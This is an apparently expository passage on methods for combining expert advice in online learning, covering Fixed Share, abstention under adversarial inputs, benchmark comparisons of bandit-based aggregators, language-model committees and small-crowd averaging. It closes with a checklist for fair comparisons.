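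*Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes a benchmark that divides the series into segments, picks an expert for each and adds up their results. The researcher has to limit the number of switches, S. With S = 0 the benchmark is the single best expert, as *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) notes, and with unlimited switches it becomes the "any expert right" oracle. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) calls a comparison with every possible sequence of experts unfair.

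The standard repair is *Fixed Share*, by Herbster and Warmuth, whose work *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) credits as the first on a best expert that changes. After the usual Hedge update, the learner moves every weight a little towards the average:

New weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α × average updated weight

With α = 0 this is Hedge, and with α = 1 the weights are always equal. A natural choice for α is the number of switches divided by T − 1, which is about 0.001 in the example. If η is 0.1, the second doctor overtakes the first about 70 rounds after the change, according to a rough calculation that ignores chance fluctuations. The learner is then right about 850 times instead of 600.

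*Explore no more* (2015) adapts Fixed Share to bandit feedback. *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (2026) goes further, with a single algorithm whose regret is of order √((S + 1)KT), up to logarithmic factors, for every S at once. This result assumes that the opponent fixes all outcomes in advance. If the opponent can react to the learner, a learner that rarely tries the worse arm may miss a long period in which that arm has become the better one, but trying it often reduces its reward if nothing has changed. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) analyses this conflict for two arms.

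A gap between an expert's recent and long-run accuracy suggests that the expert's reliability has changed, but accuracy measured over a short window is noisy. Over 50 rounds, the measured accuracy of a doctor who is right 70 percent of the time has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so a drop to 60 percent is weak evidence of a change.

### Declining to decide

An opponent may choose the cases without altering the experts or the records. Suppose a disease is present exactly when a blood value exceeds some unknown cut-off. Each possible cut-off acts as an expert, so the panel is infinite. If the learner knows that a patient at 4 was healthy and one at 6 was ill, the opponent can send a patient at 5, then another in the remaining gap, and so on, making the learner wrong as often as it likes. Ordinary patients would rarely fall in such a narrow gap.

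*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that may abstain. Ordinary cases come from a fixed distribution and the opponent inserts others, but the revealed answers are always true and one rule in the family is always right. Mistakes count against the learner in every round, but abstentions count only on ordinary cases, and the learner never finds out which cases those were.

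Their learner keeps every rule that fits the answers used so far. For a new case, it measures how much variety would remain among the rules under each possible answer. If a lot would remain under either answer, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave more variety, so every mistake removes a fixed fraction of what remains.

The guarantees depend on the family's *VC dimension* d, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. For cut-offs, d is 1. If the learner knows what ordinary cases look like, then over 10,000 rounds it makes at most 32 mistakes and, on average, abstains on no more than two ordinary cases. If it doesn't, and the opponent plans all the insertions in advance, the number of mistakes multiplied by the number of abstentions on ordinary cases is of the order of dT. For cut-offs over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the learner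 can have 100 of each, or ten mistakes and 1,000 abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. Essentially the same guarantee holds if the learner never sees the answer after abstaining, as when a clinic refers a patient elsewhere and hears nothing more.

A coordinator with a small panel needs to abstain less. If one of 32 experts is always right, the earlier limit of five mistakes holds whatever cases the opponent sends. If no expert or rule is always right, neither guarantee applies. Abstaining may still make sense when experts with equally good records suddenly disagree about a run of unusual cases. In a clinic, abstaining would mean ordering another test or asking a specialist. The delay is bad for unusual patients too, which the model leaves out.

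## What head-to-head tests have found

Guarantees don't show which method will earn more on a given panel, so researchers also compare methods on the same decisions. Abels and colleagues did this on an unusually broad range of panels, first with simulated experts and then with human raters.

### The simulated panels

Each simulated series lasted 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 rounds, with 4 to 128 experts and 4 to 128 arms. In "regression" tasks the arms' values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the second-best arm was often nearly as good as the best. In "classification" tasks one arm had a value of 1 and the others had a value of 0.

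Each expert had an error level from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In regression tasks, an expert reported the truth at level 0, pure noise at 0.5 and the reverse of the truth at 1. In classification tasks, an expert at level 0.3 gave the right answer with probability 0.7 and otherwise answered at random. Even at level 1, a classification expert would just be guessing, so only the regression tasks included experts who were worse than chance.

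In homogeneous panels, all experts had about the same error level e. In heterogeneous panels, error levels rose in equal steps from 0.2 for the best expert to 0.2 + 0.8e for the worst. The simulation also divided the experts into two camps and varied how strongly members of a camp agreed with each other.

The comparison covered six methods. The equal average chose the arm with the highest mean score. Meta-MAB and EXP4-IX, which each search for one expert to follow, also received an inverted copy of every expert. The other three were the UCB, FALCON and ILTCB versions of Meta-CMAB, which learn a weight for each expert's scores.

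### Who won where

Abels and colleagues present their results as plots of average reward, which show the following pattern.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Regression, all experts better than random | The equal average was close to optimal, with Meta-CMAB (UCB) near it |
| Regression, some experts worse than random | Meta-CMAB (UCB) won clearly |
| Classification, all panels together | Meta-CMAB (UCB) won clearly |
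| Every expert purely random | Nobody learned anything useful |
| More experts | Meta-CMAB improved, EXP4-IX slipped slightly and Meta-MAB got worse |
| More arms, classification | Rewards fell slightly for most methods and much more for EXP4-IX |
| Only 10 rounds | Meta-CMAB (UCB) already led, while Meta-MAB did about as well as chance |
| More than 100 rounds | Meta-CMAB passed the best expert on average |
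| Very long series, regression | EXP4-IX and Meta-MAB approached Meta-CMAB |

Among the Meta-CMAB versions, UCB performed best, followed by FALCON and then ILTCB. Across all settings, EXP4-IX and Meta-MAB earned rewards about halfway between those of a random policy and Meta-CMAB (UCB).

The equal average did well because the simulated noise largely cancels out. With 32 regression experts, an error level of 0.4 and independent noise, each score is 20 percent truth and 80 percent noise. One expert's scores correlate at only 0.24 with the true values, but the average of all 32 correlates at 0.82. A learner that follows one expert misses this gain, however quickly it finds the best one. Above an error level of 0.5, averaging hurts the learner because it cancels the noise and leaves the reversed truth.

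In classification tasks, even a panel that is mostly wrong can be useful. With 32 experts, 128 arms and an error level of 0.9, the right arm gets 3.4 votes on average and each wrong arm gets 0.2.

The ridge formula may explain why Meta-CMAB leads after only ten rounds, even though ten outcomes cannot determine 128 weights. After one rewarded round, each expert's weight is proportional to the score that expert gave the chosen arm. No weight is negative, so the learner starts with something like an average and corrects it as outcomes arrive.

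Abels and colleagues also compared the learned weights with the experts' true quality in 100 runs with 32 experts. Meta-CMAB's weights rose with an expert's average reward and were negative for the worst experts. EXP4-IX tended to put almost all its weight on one expert and almost none on the bad ones.

### Camps in the simulation

Abels and colleagues set the agreement within each camp to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Higher agreement reduced the rewards of the equal average and all three Meta-CMAB versions, because the panel came closer to having only two opinions. Meta-MAB's results hardly changed. EXP4-IX improved slightly, because it can settle on one expert more easily when the experts agree.

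The three levels are milder than they look. In the sampling recipe, each camp has a set of shared beliefs, and each expert uses the shared belief about an arm with probability p and a private one otherwise. Two experts in the same camp have the same noise only if both use the shared belief, which has probability p². The table shows the effect for 32 experts in two equal camps.

| Stated correlation p | Correlation of the noise, p² | Effective number of experts | Effective number if the noise correlation were p |
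|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 27.8 | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

"Medium" polarisation therefore left the combining methods with almost seven independent opinions.

The stated correlations also refer to the experts' advice, not to their errors, and the two can differ greatly. For example, two regression experts with an error level of 0.2 and independent noise give scores that correlate at 0.69, because both track the same truth. The intended correlation between camps is zero, but when noise is independent, two experts' advice can be uncorrelated only if at least one expert's advice is unrelated to the truth.

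Finally, the recipe makes each camp's noise independent of the other camps' noise. In their conclusion, Abels and colleagues describe polarisation as "two groups of experts with opposing advice". That is a different case, because opposite errors cancel in an average. The simulated loss from polarisation came from repetition within camps, so it doesn't show what happens when camps oppose each other.

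### Design choices that affect the ranking

On panels of bad experts, Meta-CMAB beats the best expert partly by reversing advice. On a homogeneous regression panel at error level 0.9, even the best real expert does much worse than chance. EXP4-IX and Meta-MAB sometimes beat the best real expert too, by following an inverted copy of an expert, so the plots don't show how much of Meta-CMAB's lead comes from combining advice.

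On good panels, the copies slowed EXP4-IX and Meta-MAB down. A coordinator who knows that all the doctors are competent would leave the copies out, so both methods could do better for that coordinator than the plots show.

Meta-CMAB and the equal average also had more information than EXP4-IX. They used every expert's score for every arm, while EXP4-IX used only each expert's top-ranked arm. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the scores to a top choice loses information, so some of Meta-CMAB's advantage may come from richer advice. EXP4-IX's learning rate came from a formula designed for worst-case sequences, and a faster rate might have worked better with these stable experts.

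Comparing homogeneous with heterogeneous panels is harder still, because their average quality differs at the same setting e. At e = 0.8, every member of a homogeneous panel has an error level of 0.8, while error levels in a heterogeneous panel range from 0.2 to 0.84 and average 0.52. The learners' better results with heterogeneous experts therefore reflect having a good expert as well as having variety.

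The summary plots average over all these settings, so Meta-CMAB's average lead depends partly on how many of the panels were worse than random. No single clinic will face that mix of panels. The raw rewards also come from tasks with different scales.

Besides the rescaled score, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers offers a possible common scale. Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, in *How Expert Confidence Can Improve Collective Decision-Making in Contextual Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, rate an expert's past performance as

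Rating = ((worst possible regret − expert's regret) / worst possible regret)^ρ

The worst possible policy gets a rating of 0, the optimal one gets 1, and ρ is chosen so that a random policy gets 0.5. The rating was designed to express confidence in an expert, but it could also put results from different tasks on one scale. However, it compresses the differences between good methods when there are many arms. When exactly one of K arms is right, an accuracy of 0.25 gets a rating of 0.5 with four arms and 0.82 with 128.

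All the simulated experts kept the same quality throughout. Abels (2025) reports in *Collective Intelligence in Decision-Making with Non-Stationary Experts* that a newer method, CORVAL, can adapt to experts whose quality changes and still surpass the best single expert.

### Three tests with human raters

Abels and colleagues then turned three existing sets of human judgements into series of decisions. For each trial they drew four raters at random and used the items that all four had judged.

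| Data set | Raters' task | Arms | Rounds per panel | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duchenne | Decide whether a smile is real or fake | 2 | About 250 | Meta-CMAB (UCB) |
| Recommendation | Judge how relevant a web page is to a topic | 3 | About 30 | Meta-CMAB (UCB) |
| Emotion | Rate six emotions from 0 to 100 | 6 | 20 | Equal average, then Meta-CMAB (UCB) |

The raters in the emotion task were fairly similar in quality and better than random, as in the simulations that favoured the equal average. Rater quality varied more in the other two tasks, and the equal average did much worse there. Meta-CMAB outperformed the best rater in two of the three data sets.

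The benchmark was whichever of the four raters turned out to have the best record, which is demanding in a short series because one rater will often do well partly through luck. If four raters each have a 70 percent chance of being right in any round and err independently, the best record after 30 rounds is about 79 percent on average.

Many items in the smile and web-page data had no known answer, so Abels and colleagues drew a fifth rater and treated that person's judgement as the truth. The learner was therefore learning to agree with the fifth rater. If that rater is right 70 percent of the time on a two-option task and errs independently of everyone else, a learner with a true accuracy of 80 percent would score 62 percent, and one with a true accuracy of 70 percent would score 58 percent. The ranking would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from ten percentage points to four. If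 the fifth rater shares a bias with one of the other four, the learner gains by trusting that person, and even the ranking can be wrong.

Each panel also went through its items in ten random orders. This makes the results depend less on any one order but adds no new people or items. The human results support the pattern in the simulations, but two of the three data sets measure how well a method predicts another rater, which may differ from how well it finds the truth.

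### Committees of language models

Liu and Etesami tested their two committee algorithms on simulated experts and on language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which newer models have since overtaken. The models answered school mathematics problems (GSM8K), everyday reasoning questions (CommonsenseQA) and yes-or-no questions (BoolQ). One algorithm, elimination, drops weak experts and gives the rest one vote each, while the other, the weighted vote, can give experts unequal votes. Liu and Etesami compared elimination with combinatorial UCB, a bandit algorithm for choosing combinations, and the weighted vote with the "zooming" algorithm, which searches a continuous space of options.

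The table gives Liu and Etesami's main results for series of up to 10,000 rounds. The last column, added here to their comparison, shows the accuracy of the best simulated expert or of Microsoft's phi-4, the best of the nine language models in their tests of each model alone.

| Panel | Method | Regret | Final accuracy | Baseline's regret | Baseline's final accuracy | Best single expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
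| 20 simulated experts | Elimination | 546 | 0.980 | 6,932 | 0.370 | 0.910 |
| GSM8K, 9 models | Weighted vote | 587 | 0.927 | 3,443 | 0.604 | 0.927 |
| CommonsenseQA, 5 models | Elimination | 677 | 0.810 | 1,065 | 0.664 | 0.789 |
| BoolQ, 5 models | Weighted vote | 361 | 0.735 | 740 | 0.694 | 0.716 |

Both algorithms easily beat their baselines, but the baselines were weak. Combinatorial UCB ended at 0.370 on a panel where a randomly chosen expert would be right half the time. The comparison did not include the best single model, an equal vote or EXP4.

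On GSM8K, the committee did no better than phi-4 alone. The formula Liu and Etesami use would give phi-4 a log-odds weight of 2.54 and the next best model, DeepSeek-R1, a weight of 1.36. The other seven models were right less than half the time, so they would get zero weight if negative weights were not allowed. Phi-4 would then outweigh all the others combined, so the best weighted vote would always match its answer.

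A learner using a simple rule would have discovered this faster. It would follow a randomly drawn model for the first 100 questions, then always follow the model with the best record so far. Because the learner sees whether every model was right, it would almost certainly rank phi-4 first by then. It would get about 53 fewer right answers than if it had followed phi-4 from the start, while the weighted vote got 587 fewer.

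The case for committees is stronger on the simulated panel, where elimination reached 0.980 and the best expert 0.910, but those experts were designed to be independent. On CommonsenseQA, the best possible committee scored 0.810. This matches what a formula that assumes independent errors predicts from the individual accuracies of phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma. Liu and Etesami define their performance measure by that formula, although a table caption calls the result empirical accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the two-point gain over phi-4 would remain if the models tended to fail on the same questions. In Kohli's study, the nine language-model judges fell 7 to 22 points short of what independence predicted.

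In some of the extended results, learning a committee would have reduced accuracy over the time available. With nine models on BoolQ, the best weighted vote would score 0.763, but after 1,000 rounds the algorithm had reached only 0.675, below phi-4's 0.716. On one simulated panel of nine mediocre experts, the best vote would score 0.644 and the best expert 0.634, while the algorithm had reached 0.606 after 2,000 rounds. Combining could add so little that the coordinator would have done better to look for one good expert.

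Liu and Etesami also compared their algorithms with each other. On a simulated panel of nine experts, the weighted vote had slightly lower regret than elimination (200 against 216). In a comparison of three-expert panels, the difference was larger (203 against 393), but the best achievable accuracy was 0.89 for one algorithm and 0.68 for the other. Regret is measured against that best, so the three-expert comparison doesn't show which algorithm made better decisions.

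The published entries for the six-model GSM8K test are also inconsistent. The table gives a best achievable accuracy of 0.927, but the list of models leaves out phi-4, and none of the others scored above 0.795 alone. The table or the list must be wrong. This doesn't affect the nine-model result.

### Small groups of good judges

A simple compromise between following the best expert and averaging everyone is to rank the experts by their records and average the top few. Mannes, Soll and Larrick tested this on numerical estimates in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), a manuscript of the study they later published as *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014).

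The manuscript covers 40 laboratory data sets, in which nearly 1,400 people made 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices. It also covers about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. For each question, Mannes and colleagues divided a method's absolute error by the average member's, so a score of 0.63 means the method's error was 37 percent smaller. The scores for small crowds are averages over groups of two to ten people.

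| Estimate used | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best member in the previous round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best member over all earlier rounds | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average of the whole crowd | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Small crowd, ranked on the previous round | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small crowd, ranked on all earlier rounds | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Small crowds beat the best member in all four comparisons, but they clearly beat the whole crowd only for economic forecasts when the ranking used the previous round. In the laboratory data, small crowds ranked on the full record had a lower average error than the whole crowd, but the difference was just within the range that chance could explain.

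The best size for a small crowd depended on how many earlier results were available. In the laboratory data, with only one earlier result, a small crowd needed five people to match the whole crowd, and no small crowd beat it. With the full record, two people matched the whole crowd and seven beat it. For the economists, the top three from the previous round were enough to beat the panel's average. A coordinator who can't test several sizes could reasonably start with three to six people, the range that Mannes and colleagues recommend.

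The "best member" here is the person who looked best beforehand, while Abels and colleagues used the best expert in hindsight. A coordinator can follow the person who looked best beforehand, but that person is much easier to beat because past accuracy may not last. In the manuscript's example, the economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 forecasters in a *Wall Street Journal* survey for the second half of 2005. For the first half of 2006, Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

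People often prefer to follow a single expert anyway. In another of the experiments, 80 students earned money by choosing which of 11 economists' interest-rate forecasts to use over 24 periods. Students who had to choose between one economist and the average of all 11 picked one economist 80 percent of the time. Students who could also average any group of economists they chose picked a single economist only 13 percent of the time, and their errors were slightly smaller. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by always using the average of all 11.

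Students who used groups mostly picked two economists, which was too few. Always averaging the top two from the previous period gave an average error of 0.51, compared with 0.48 for the whole panel, 0.47 for the top three and 0.46 for the top six. These differences are small, and the best group size was known only afterwards. Choosing a small crowd also requires records for every expert, which a learner under bandit feedback may lack.

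Results also depend on how experts are ranked. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* measures each judge's contribution relative to the group and gives weight only to those who contribute positively. In a test with 1,233 judges and almost 200 current events, this method beat equal weighting and weighting by absolute performance.

Choosing the right people may matter more than the method for combining their opinions. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared prediction markets, where people trade on future events, with polls that combine people's stated forecasts. Elite forecasters' advantage over the next tier was substantially larger than the difference between markets and polls.

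### A checklist for a fair comparison

The problems in these studies suggest the following rules for testing a new method.

1. Include simple rivals. Run the equal vote, the expert with the best record so far and the average of the top three to six experts on the same rounds as the new method.

2. Report the best expert both ways, as chosen from earlier rounds and in hindsight. If any method can reverse advice, count the reversed experts as candidates too.

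3. Calculate the best fixed combination wherever the data allow it. Without it, nobody can tell whether a learner did badly because it learned slowly or because the panel had little to offer.

4. Give every method the same advice and the same feedback. If one method needs scores from all 32 experts and another consults one expert per round, state what each would cost.

5. Tune all the methods with equal care, on rounds that the final test does not use. A baseline with worst-case settings shouldn't compete against a method that its inventors have adjusted to the task.

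6. Change one property of the panel at a time. To study unequal experts, keep their average quality fixed while increasing the spread.

7. Measure error correlations in the simulated data instead of relying on the setting that was meant to produce them. For polarised panels, test camps whose errors are independent, camps that share errors and camps that err in opposite directions.

8. Use outcomes that don't depend on another rater's opinion. If that is impossible, repeat the test with several reference raters and check whether the ranking changes.

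9. Show results for each type of task and panel before averaging them. Include early rounds as well as the final accuracy, because a clinic with 100 patients never reaches round 10,000.

10. Run the methods on the same cases and test the difference between them. Suppose two methods are each right about 80 percent of the time, differ by two percentage points in accuracy, and have different results in 20 percent of rounds. With the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, detecting the difference takes about 3,900 shared rounds, or about 6,300 rounds for each method if they face separate cases.

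11. Repeat the test with new experts and new cases. Reshuffling the same four people's answers cannot show how the method would work with another four.
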